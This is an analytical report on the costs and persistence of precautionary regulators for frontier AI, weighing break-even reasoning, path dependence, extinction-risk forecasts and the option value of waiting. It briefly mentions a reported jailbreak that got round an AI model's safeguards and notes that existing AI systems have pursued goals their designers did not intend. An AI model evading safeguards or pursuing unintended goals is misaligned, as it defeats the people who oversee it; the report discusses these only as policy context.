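# The costs and persistence of regulators created for uncertain risks

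## What is a precautionary regulator, and what could it cost?

A precautionary regulator is a public body created to guard against a harm whose existence or size is still uncertain. Governments create many other regulators after harm has occurred. They set up mine inspectorates, for example, because miners were already dying. A precautionary regulator is based on a forecast, which may be wrong. Governments have created such regulators for nuclear power, new medicines and genetic engineering. Since 2023, several have done so for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

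Supporters of precautionary regulators often accept that the danger may never appear, but argue that the harm from creating a regulator unnecessarily would be small and limited. Opponents answer that regulators outlast the worries that led to their creation, widen their powers, come under the influence of interested parties and hold back the activity they oversee.

In June 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an independent AI safety agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked nuclear power. That same month, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, former White House "AI czar" David Sacks warned that an "FDA for AI", named after the Food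 and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, could erase a US lead of only six to nine months.

In September, Khanna (2026) called for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" and for AI models to be certified before release. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described the plan as a stricter alternative to a Senate bill that her sources thought was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

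Taken literally, "blocked" is too strong. Tamborrino and Camacho (2026), in *'The opportunity is here'*, reported that the NRC had given TerraPower a permit to build a full commercial advanced reactor, and that TerraPower's chief executive no longer considered the federal licence the highest hurdle. But it was the first such permit, so a milder version of Scholl's complaint may still hold. Burns, Ahn and colleagues also argue, in *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences*, that public trust in nuclear power depends on a credible NRC. If they are right, a country without such a regulator might have built fewer reactors.

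### Four outcomes

How the decision turns out depends on whether the danger is real and whether the government built the regulator.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent or minor |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator built** | The regulator prevents or reduces the harm, if its safeguards work | False alarm: society pays for protection it did not need |
| **No regulator** | Missed risk: the harm arrives and no adequate safeguard is in place | Society avoids both the harm and the cost of regulating |

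A false alarm occurs when the risk that justified the regulator turns out to be absent or minor. A missed risk occurs when the danger is real and no adequate safeguard was in place. Both can be hard to identify even afterwards, because a regulator that prevents every accident leaves the same accident-free record as one that had nothing to prevent.

Break-even analysis is a simple way to compare the outcomes. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, include it among the methods for judging AI rules when costs and benefits are too uncertain for an ordinary cost-benefit study. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the share of that harm the regulator would prevent, and *C* the regulator's full cost. On average, the regulator is worth building when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is *C* / (*e* × *H*). If the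 harm would be $1 trillion and a regulator costing $10 billion would prevent a fifth of it, the break-even probability is 5%. If the regulator's true cost is $100 billion, the break-even probability rises to 50%.

Most public argument about AI concerns *p* and *H*, but Scholl's objection is about *C*. Khanna's side is strongest if *C* has a ceiling that somebody can state in advance.

The table leaves out two complications. First, a government can build a regulator and still miss the risk because it guarded against the wrong thing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives a small example from copyright. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. If the same thing happened with a grave danger, the country would bear both the cost of regulating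 and the harm.

Estimating the cost of a regulator is also complicated because governments without one still intervene. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users in real time, and it withdrew both models from the public worldwide. The Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on 30 June. No agency had a statutory mandate to license AI at the time. A fair estimate of what a regulator costs would therefore compare it with such improvised restrictions as well as with an open market.

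### Weak and strong precaution

The usual justification for acting before the evidence is conclusive is the precautionary principle, which covers positions with very different consequences. Under weak forms, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, but the regulator can still weigh what action would cost. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, contains a weak form. It provides that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Winter and Bullock also classify the European Union's version as weak, since it counts the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate.

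Strong forms of precaution put the burden of proof on innovators, who must show that an activity that might endanger health or safety is safe before they proceed. Winter and Bullock call this bad policy because it ignores the chance that the regulation will do more harm than the risk. Some technologies also cannot meet this standard. Lau and colleagues recount that during the June dispute, White House officials at first said they would allow the two models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get round its safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. The administration eventually lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the particular jailbreak and made further commitments.

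A more careful argument for strong precaution applies only to catastrophes. If a harm such as human extinction counts as infinitely bad, then even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it settles anything about AI. They say that restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall danger, since authoritarian states would continue the research, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The second reply is the stronger one, because if either policy could lead to an infinite loss, multiplying by probabilities no longer gives an answer, and regulators have to estimate which policy makes catastrophe less likely.

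Gibson and Tang take a middle position. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution with AI because it could cause near-existential harm, but should treat each regulation as an investment that they can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. How well this approach works depends on the government's ability to revise and abandon regulations.

### Information, rules and approval

People on both sides use "regulator" for bodies with very different powers. Some only gather information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, is close to this type because it works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Other bodies write rules that companies must follow, and punish breaches. Approval regulation goes further and forbids a company to sell or use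 a product until a public body has licensed it, as the NRC does for reactors and the FDA does for medicines.

These regulators differ in what happens when officials do nothing. If an information-gathering body is slow or short of staff, companies release their products anyway. Under a rule-writing body, they can do the same if they follow the existing rules. Under approval regulation, an unanswered application keeps the product off the market, so every month of delay is a loss even if officials never refuse anything. Sacks's remark about a lead of six to nine months therefore applies most to approval regulation and very little to information gathering.

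Actual proposals combine these powers. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, described the bill that Khanna was planning in September. Its agency would write safety rules, place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and license both the training and the deployment of models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June, would not require licenses, but it would make the largest developers publish safety plans, undergo audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, proposes that CAISI set safety thresholds and raise them as practice improves. Companies that met the thresholds would gain protection from state AI laws.

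A body's real power can also differ from its formal power. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review. By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models, at the White House's request, to a small set of organisations that the White House had vetted. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, was writing about what was in effect approval regulation, under a framework that the administration had not published.

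### What a false alarm costs

The public budget, which a legislature votes on each year, is the easiest cost to see. It pays for staff, laboratories and secure computers. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on building the expertise to regulate, while holding off on burdensome rules. They would accept even a 95% chance of wasting the money, given what they think is at stake. Their argument depends on the other costs staying negligible.

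Companies pay the compliance costs, which include audits, documentation, legal advice and, under Khanna's bill, extensive liability insurance. Accountants can measure most of these costs. Vague duties increase them, because companies must guess what will satisfy the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, objects that the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework does not define. Experts also do not agree on how to test for loss of control or for a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

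Forgone benefits are the value of products, research or services that regulation delayed or prevented. They do not appear in anyone's accounts, and estimating them requires guessing what would have happened without the regulation. The June controls show how such losses might arise. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the government over what it called "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Uncertainty alone may have wider effects. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand warns that developers who expect sudden restrictions may delay releases or move resources away from frontier work, and that customers may keep American models out of critical systems. These are predictions about unpredictable intervention. A regulator with published standards might reduce this part of the loss, even while adding to compliance costs.

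Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, makes the common argument that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation always kills an industry, but it is weaker evidence that forgone benefits are small, because a thriving industry consists only of the products that got through regulation.

Finally, a false alarm can make later choices harder. Part of this is sunk cost, meaning money and effort that nobody can recover if the decision is reversed. Another part is a loss of option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A government can in principle repeal a licensing system when the danger fails to appear, but by then the system may be very hard to remove.

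### Why early choices are hard to undo

Path dependence means that early decisions make later alternatives more costly or harder to reach. The political scientist Paul Pierson gave an influential account of it in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He uses "increasing returns" to mean that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than changing course.

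One of his illustrations is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three, and after three reds in a row it is four in five. The proportion of red eventually settles, but nobody can predict where, and early draws affect the result far more than late ones.

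Pierson took four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who had studied competition between technologies. All four would apply to an agency that licenses AI models:

- Set-up costs are high. Once the government has paid for the laboratories and hired the specialists, keeping the agency needs only its running costs, while a replacement would have to start from nothing.
- People learn. Examiners and company lawyers become skilled at the existing procedure, and an untried alternative looks worse beside it.
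- Coordination adds value as others join in. If insurers, courts and foreign governments come to rely on the licence, abolishing it would disrupt all of them.
- Expectations reinforce themselves. Companies that expect the licence to last plan their products around it, and then have a reason to want it kept.

Pierson argues that these effects are often stronger in politics than in markets. A firm with an inefficient method may lose its customers to a rival, but a public agency rarely has a rival. Politicians also tend to focus on the short term, which makes a reform with immediate drawbacks and distant benefits unattractive to them. The people who design an institution also often make it difficult to change in order to bind their successors.

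All of this can happen even if the early choice was a good one. Waiting is not always better, because having no regulator also creates path dependence. Companies and investors build around the absence of rules and then resist new ones. Winter and Bullock argue that path dependence is a reason to avoid early prescriptive rules, but they also point out that recruiting experts and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that begins only when the danger is plain may be too late. The order of steps also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress displaces state AI laws before the federal system can function, neither will be operating in the meantime.

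Path dependence makes change difficult but not impossible. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration has forced career experts out of the NRC and that officials are rapidly rewriting thousands of pages of nuclear regulation. New agencies may be even easier to redirect. In *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which casts doubt on how independent an AI agency could be. A president can use such powers to change a regulator's leaders and priorities within months, but only Congress can repeal a licensing requirement set by statute.

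## Is the cost of an unnecessary regulator bounded?

A cost is bounded if someone can state its maximum in advance. Because governments find regulators hard to remove, a regulator's maximum cost depends on its starting cost, how fast its yearly cost grows, and how long it lasts. Most arguments that AI regulation would be cheap cover only the starting cost.

### The case for a small and limited cost

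Winter and Bullock make the strongest case that preparing for a danger that never appears would cost little. They want to build expertise early because they think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. They think their measures would barely burden companies, so the costs would be "measurable in taxpayer dollars". One example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. By their account, it would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months.

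A regulator's public budget does have a ceiling, because a legislature sets it. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money, and think the other 5% would justify it "a thousand times over". For that to be literally true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the spending, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. That is conceivable for a technology on the scale they describe. But the 5% has to be the chance that this spending improves matters by that much, which is harder to believe than a 5% chance that AI will be transformative.

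The argument also works only for the measures chosen, which exclude licensing. It supports an information-gathering body with a fixed budget. If a later legislature gave that body power to license models, the original limit on its cost would no longer apply.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what safety rules would cost AI companies. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which the largest developers publish safety policies and test their models for catastrophic abilities. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests, and he estimated their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected a next-generation model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing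 would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

People at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If American developers could previously train a model ten times as big as China's best, a total cost of about 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

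In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan objected to the method. He argued that a company cannot separate safety work from everything else it does, because the extra coordination slows every round of development. He pointed to Facebook, where the legal department makes up about 2.5% of the staff but, in his view, slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Alexander replied in the comments that his tenfold increase already covered this friction and that Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra expense, but said friction limits a company's speed and does not behave like a tax.

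An invented example shows why they could both be right. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every ten months, and a mandatory review adds a month to each. The review might cost very little money, but twelve generations would take eleven years instead of ten. If the review delayed only the first generation, the developer would stay one month behind.

Neither writer has good data on which case is more realistic. Alexander's 1% comes from conversations with unnamed insiders, and Krishnan did not measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. One of Krishnan's readers said that the leading laboratories already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, making those measures compulsory would add little cost or safety.

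Alexander thought that Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires yearly assessments for any school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions, might do damage that would be hard to measure. He also accepted that future safety rules might be strong enough to slow American AI substantially. Krishnan thinks rules normally grow stronger over time, and describes regulation as a ratchet. He cites finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks, where sensible safeguards kept expanding.

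### What happens if the cost grows

A simple formula illustrates how much expansion matters, though it is not an estimate for any real agency. *C* is the regulator's cost in its first year (in the break-even formula, *C* stood for the whole cost), and *g* is the rate at which the yearly cost grows. The discount rate *r* is how much less people care about a cost for each year it is delayed. The termination rate *h* is the chance per year that the government closes the regulator.

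After *t* years, the yearly cost has grown to *C* × e^(*gt*). The chance that the regulator still exists is e^(−*ht*), and discounting multiplies the cost by e^(−*rt*). Multiplying the three together and adding up all future years gives

expected total cost = *C* / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

as long as *r* + *h* is greater than *g*. If growth equals or exceeds *r* + *h*, the total has no finite limit.

For a regulator that costs $100 million in its first year, with a discount rate of 3% and a termination rate of 2%, the results are:

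| Yearly growth in cost | Expected total cost | Part that falls in the first 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2% | $3.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 4% | $10 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 5% | No finite limit | $5 billion |

If the regulator's annual cost grows by 5% a year, the growth cancels out the effects of discounting and possible closure. Every future year then adds the same $100 million to the expected total, so the total has no limit. This threshold is sensitive to the termination rate. A rate of 2% implies an average life of fifty years, which researchers can check against the history of agency closures. If governments never closed regulators, the total would have no limit even at 3% growth.

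The cost cannot grow forever, because society cannot lose more than everything the regulated activity would have produced, plus what it spends on regulating. At 5% a year, a cost of $100 million would take about 138 years to reach $100 billion. The table also suggests that opponents should be careful with the word "unlimited". Over the first fifty years, the fastest-growing regulator costs less than three times as much as the one that never grows. The rest of the difference comes later, and nobody can forecast that far ahead.

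Forgone benefits are a more immediate problem for the claim that the cost is small. Suppose the regulated activity is worth $500 billion a year and the regulator prevents 2% of it. The loss is $10 billion a year, a hundred times the $100 million budget. The expected total is $200 billion even with no growth. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion harm, of which the regulator would prevent a fifth, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 100%.

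These losses can also grow when no official widens the rules and the legislature caps the agency's budget. If a regulator always blocks 2% of an industry, and the industry grows by 10% a year, the forgone benefit from the blocked products grows at the same rate.

### Does the risk of extinction settle the matter?

Supporters of regulation can reply that even $200 billion is trivial compared with human extinction. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives is valued at only $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A regulator that cost $200 billion and removed a fifth of the risk would be worth building if the probability of extinction were above about one in 8,000. This is a powerful argument, but it depends on estimates of that probability and of how much the regulator would reduce it.

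*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) disputes the first of these estimates. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters must rely on judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with specialist forecasting skills was 0.38%.

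Both numbers are far above one in 8,000, so the disagreement between the groups would not change the decision. But Narayanan and Kapoor think both could be much too high, and that forecasters' track records could not reveal the error. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. A good record on ordinary events therefore cannot show whether a forecast of 1% should have been one in a million, and at one in a million the $200 billion regulator would fail the test.

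Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds to basing policy on forecasts of extinction. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify the restriction to them, and that a guess is a poor justification. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in reply that numerical forecasts at least let people check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress but object to forecasts of extinction.

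In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) defends regulating without precise probabilities. He notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification although they could only estimate the risks. He also thinks forecasters can break the path to extinction into steps and look for evidence on each. For example, existing AI systems have pursued goals that their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

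Where a technology carries a serious chance of catastrophe, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. But maximin cannot show that the cost of regulating is acceptable, because it counts a cost only if that cost affects the worst outcome. It may not even favour regulation. If extinction remains possible with a regulator, the worst outcome is the same either way, and the choice depends on probabilities again. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers thought the benefits it prevented were likely to outweigh the harms.

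How much the regulator would help is just as uncertain. If the $200 billion regulator removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 2.5%, which is below the AI experts' median forecast but well above the other group's. Alexander and Krishnan ended up disagreeing about this too. Alexander accepted that regulation would probably be neutral or harmful in most futures, but thought that giving up safety rules for a 1 to 2% gain in speed was "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Krishnan agreed that this was true in some possible futures, but doubted that the rules under discussion would reduce the danger much.

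### Lives lost through delay

Delay could also lead to more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a serious subject. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

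His simplest model includes only people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, if all goes well, they would die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore raises their average life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

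In a more realistic version of the model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is zero when the risk starts at 5%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. The best delay is longer when he assumes that people care less about the distant future, or that extra centuries of life are worth less than the first decades. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so in many versions of the model the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

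The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because that gives an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. In the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Matthew Barnett used a similar figure to argue that a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points to benefit people now alive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, accepted that threshold and thought a pause at the right moment would reduce the risk by more than ten points. Barnett doubted the reduction would be that large, because he put the total risk at not much more than 10%.

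Critics mostly criticized what Bostrom left out. Häggström (2026) complained in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis ignores future generations and the wishes of people who would refuse such a gamble. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader said the paper's moral framework predetermined its answer. Others objected that AI might cause something worse than death, such as permanent servitude, or that ordinary medical research might extend lives without AI.

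Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the framework as a complete moral view but thought it deserved some weight alongside others. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays. He also wrote in his paper that its results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Despite the critics' objections, the harm from a false alarm about AI could still be large. An unnecessary regulator would delay little of great value if AI never becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, but it could delay cures for millions of people if AI becomes extremely powerful and turns out to be safe. Arguments for preparing early usually assume that AI may become very powerful, so their supporters cannot judge the harm of a false alarm by the first case alone.

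Bostrom also explains how a temporary restriction could become permanent. Each time the date for lifting it arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. He thinks this is less likely when a leading company pauses on its own, because its pause ends when competitors catch up. Competition limits a government moratorium less, and an international one less still.

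### Could a regulator increase the danger?

This report has so far assumed that an unnecessary regulator can, at worst, waste money and delay useful things. Some critics argue that a regulator could also make a catastrophe more likely. The share of harm prevented in the break-even formula would then be negative, and the regulator would not be worth creating at any price.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn illustrates this with short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her work on its trouble recognising faces with tattoos and piercings, because the regulator will not approve the model otherwise. In another, an agency lets defence contractors use enormous computing power but refuses to allow a harmless study of how models work. The others describe a ban that drives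 research to countries less concerned about safety, and a licensing rule that wipes out open-source models and leaves a few companies in control. 1a3orn presents these as patterns, not predictions. The mechanisms are plausible, but fictional examples cannot show how often they would occur.

Tabarrok gives a more general reason to expect such failures. Politicians have little incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the victims would live in other countries and it might come long after the next election. But they have strong incentives to develop military AI and to protect well-organised interest groups. He cites nuclear technology, where governments built enormous arsenals while holding back civilian power. He also cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, which environmentalists won in 1970 and which now obstructs clean energy because it has exemptions for oil and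 gas projects but not for wind and solar farms.

Several replies weaken this argument. One reader said that companies, which Tabarrok would leave in charge, may plan no further than the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that owners have a reason to plan ahead because a company's value today reflects its expected future earnings. That holds for ordinary business risks, but most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on people other than the owners. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI regulation is unsafe*, pointed out that governments can pursue military AI whether or not they regulate private companies. Rules that slowed commercial research might even slow military AI, which depends on it.

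In response to the fear that research will move abroad, Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that if rival countries all abandon safeguards to win a race, they will all be in danger, including the winner. This is a good reason for countries to agree on common rules, but it is less helpful to a country deciding whether to act alone.

Kokotajlo replied to Tabarrok that supporters of AI regulation already know it often goes wrong, but believe that having none would be even more dangerous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was unconvinced, and thought the strict controls favoured by the most worried people might themselves lead to disaster, either through totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. He argued that these added risks could outweigh the protection for someone who puts the danger from AI at 10%, even if they would be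 worth taking for someone who puts it at 80%.

Kokotajlo shared some of this concern and did not want more regulation of every kind. At minimum, he proposed requiring developers to tell the public what their most advanced internal systems can do and to justify their claims that those systems are safe. Such a rule would give officials no power to refuse a model or ration computing power, so none of 1a3orn's stories could happen the way 1a3orn describes.

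## Is it better to wait for evidence before acting?

A government that is unsure about a danger can wait until it knows more before deciding whether to create a regulator. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for pollution. Their answer depends largely on whether acting unnecessarily or waiting too long would be harder to undo.

### Option value

People who expect to learn more about an action's effects should make smaller irreversible commitments now than people who expect to learn nothing. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, published this basic result in 1974, and Pommeret and Prieur (2009) summarise it this way in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*.

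Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. The dam would bring a net gain of $100 million if the valley is ordinary, but a net loss of $80 million if it contains something valuable, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth $10 million on average, so the dam passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a one-year survey would show whether the valley contains something valuable, the government could wait and build only if it doesn't. Waiting would then be worth $50 million on average, minus the cost of a year's delay. The $40 million difference, before that cost, is the option value of waiting.

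This reasoning favours early action on pollution that never goes away, because emitting it is an irreversible commitment. But regulation can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of power stations that have to install scrubbers to clean their emissions. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, the owners can't recover the money they spent on the scrubbers.

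Sunk costs are a reason to wait for evidence, but permanent damage is a reason to act early. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility, so it overvalues policies with sunk costs and undervalues those that prevent permanent damage. Pindyck reports that when the economist Charles Kolstad included both in one model, uncertainty could raise or lower the best level of pollution.

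### Pindyck's two-period model

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses an example to show how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. About 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. The government can permanently end the emissions with a policy that costs $2 billion, none of which it can recover. In ten years, the yearly harm from each ton will settle at either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Pindyck discounts future costs and benefits at 4% a year.

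At $20 a ton, future emissions would do damage worth $2.5 billion today. Adopting the policy now therefore has a net value of $0.5 billion, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it.

If the government waits and the harm turns out to be $30 a ton, the policy will prevent $3.75 billion of damage for $2 billion, a gain of $1.75 billion. If the harm turns out to be $10 a ton, the policy would prevent only $1.25 billion of damage, so the government will not adopt it and the gain will be zero. The average gain is $0.875 billion. Because that gain is ten years away, it is worth $0.587 billion today, which makes waiting better than acting now by $0.087 billion.

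Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result (values in billions of dollars):

| Case | Act now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.59 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollution disappears half as fast | 1.00 | 0.84 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | 0.68 | 0.59 | Act now, by 0.098 |
| Harm will be $0 or $40 a ton | 0.50 | 1.01 | Wait, by 0.506 |

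When the government can recover 90% of the cost, it can adopt the policy now and reverse it if the harm turns out to be low. Reversing it would recover $1.8 billion but cause $1.25 billion of damage from renewed pollution. Acting now is better than waiting whenever the government can recover more than about 75% of the cost. If it could recover less than 62.5%, it would never reverse the policy, because the damage would exceed the money recovered.

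The last row of the table is the most surprising, since a worse possible outcome makes waiting more attractive. If the government delayed the policy by ten years whatever it learned, the delay would allow about $0.82 billion of extra damage and save about $0.66 billion by postponing the $2 billion payment, so it would be a mistake. Waiting is better in the original example only because the government can drop the policy if the harm turns out to be low, which avoids spending $2 billion to prevent $1.25 billion of damage. The option to drop it is worth about $0.25 billion today. If the harm turns out to be high, the government adopts the policy anyway.

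Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". When the low outcome is harmless, a government that waits avoids wasting the whole $2 billion, so waiting becomes much more valuable. But the principle holds only if the average harm stays the same. If the possible harms were $10 and $50, the average would be $30, and acting now would be better by about $0.33 billion under the same formula. People who disagree about AI usually disagree about the average harm as well as the range.

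Pindyck also modeled a government that could choose how far to cut emissions, with each further cut costing more than the last. Waiting was slightly better when the first ton cost $4,000 to eliminate, but acting now was better when it cost $1,000. A government should therefore be more willing to act early if the first steps are cheap.

In a more complex version, information arrives continually and the government can act at any time. Under Pindyck's main assumptions, acting was then the best choice only if the expected benefits were more than twice the costs. Pommeret and Prieur object that damage in this version is irreversible in a way that creates no option value. In their own model, pollution cannot be removed once it is there. The best level of pollution was higher than it would have been without any irreversibility when a clean-up policy was cheap, but lower when the policy was expensive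 enough. It was also lower with the values they thought realistic.

### What changes when the policy is a regulator?

To apply Pindyck's example to a regulator, one would have to replace the $2 billion with the regulator's expected lifetime cost. Even then, the example would be a poor match for a body that guards against catastrophe.

In his bad outcome, the government can still adopt the policy in year ten and stop all further emissions, but a catastrophe might leave nothing to protect. If waiting added a 1% chance of a loss worth more than $8.7 billion today, it would no longer be better than acting now.

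The policy also works as well in year ten as it would today, which is unrealistic for harms that spread. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may no longer help by the time they know more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a similar rule in its discussion of climate change models. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a high risk of sudden change favour early action.

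Pindyck assumes that the government always reverses the policy when that is worthwhile, but a real government may keep a regulator for political reasons after the danger has failed to appear. In the example where 90% of the cost is recoverable, acting now is better only if the chance that the government would reverse the policy is above about 47%. Most of a regulator's costs are annual and would stop when it closed, but it may still not pass the 75% test easily, because closing it would not bring back the products that companies had abandoned in the meantime.

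### How would society learn whether AI is dangerous?

In Pindyck's example, the information arrives at a set time no matter what anyone does. Economists who have applied this kind of reasoning to AI disagree mainly about whether that assumption is realistic.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. The damage would be worth one to five times the output of each industry using the technology, and half of those industries would be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated probability of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

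Under these assumptions, industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. The best transition takes about 40 years if the technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology raises growth more, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future.

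This result depends on the damage being larger than the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, adoption should still be gradual, but faster progress is a reason to speed up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they suggest is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until society is more confident that it is safe.

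Acemoglu and Lensman warn that nobody knows the right values for their model, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more.

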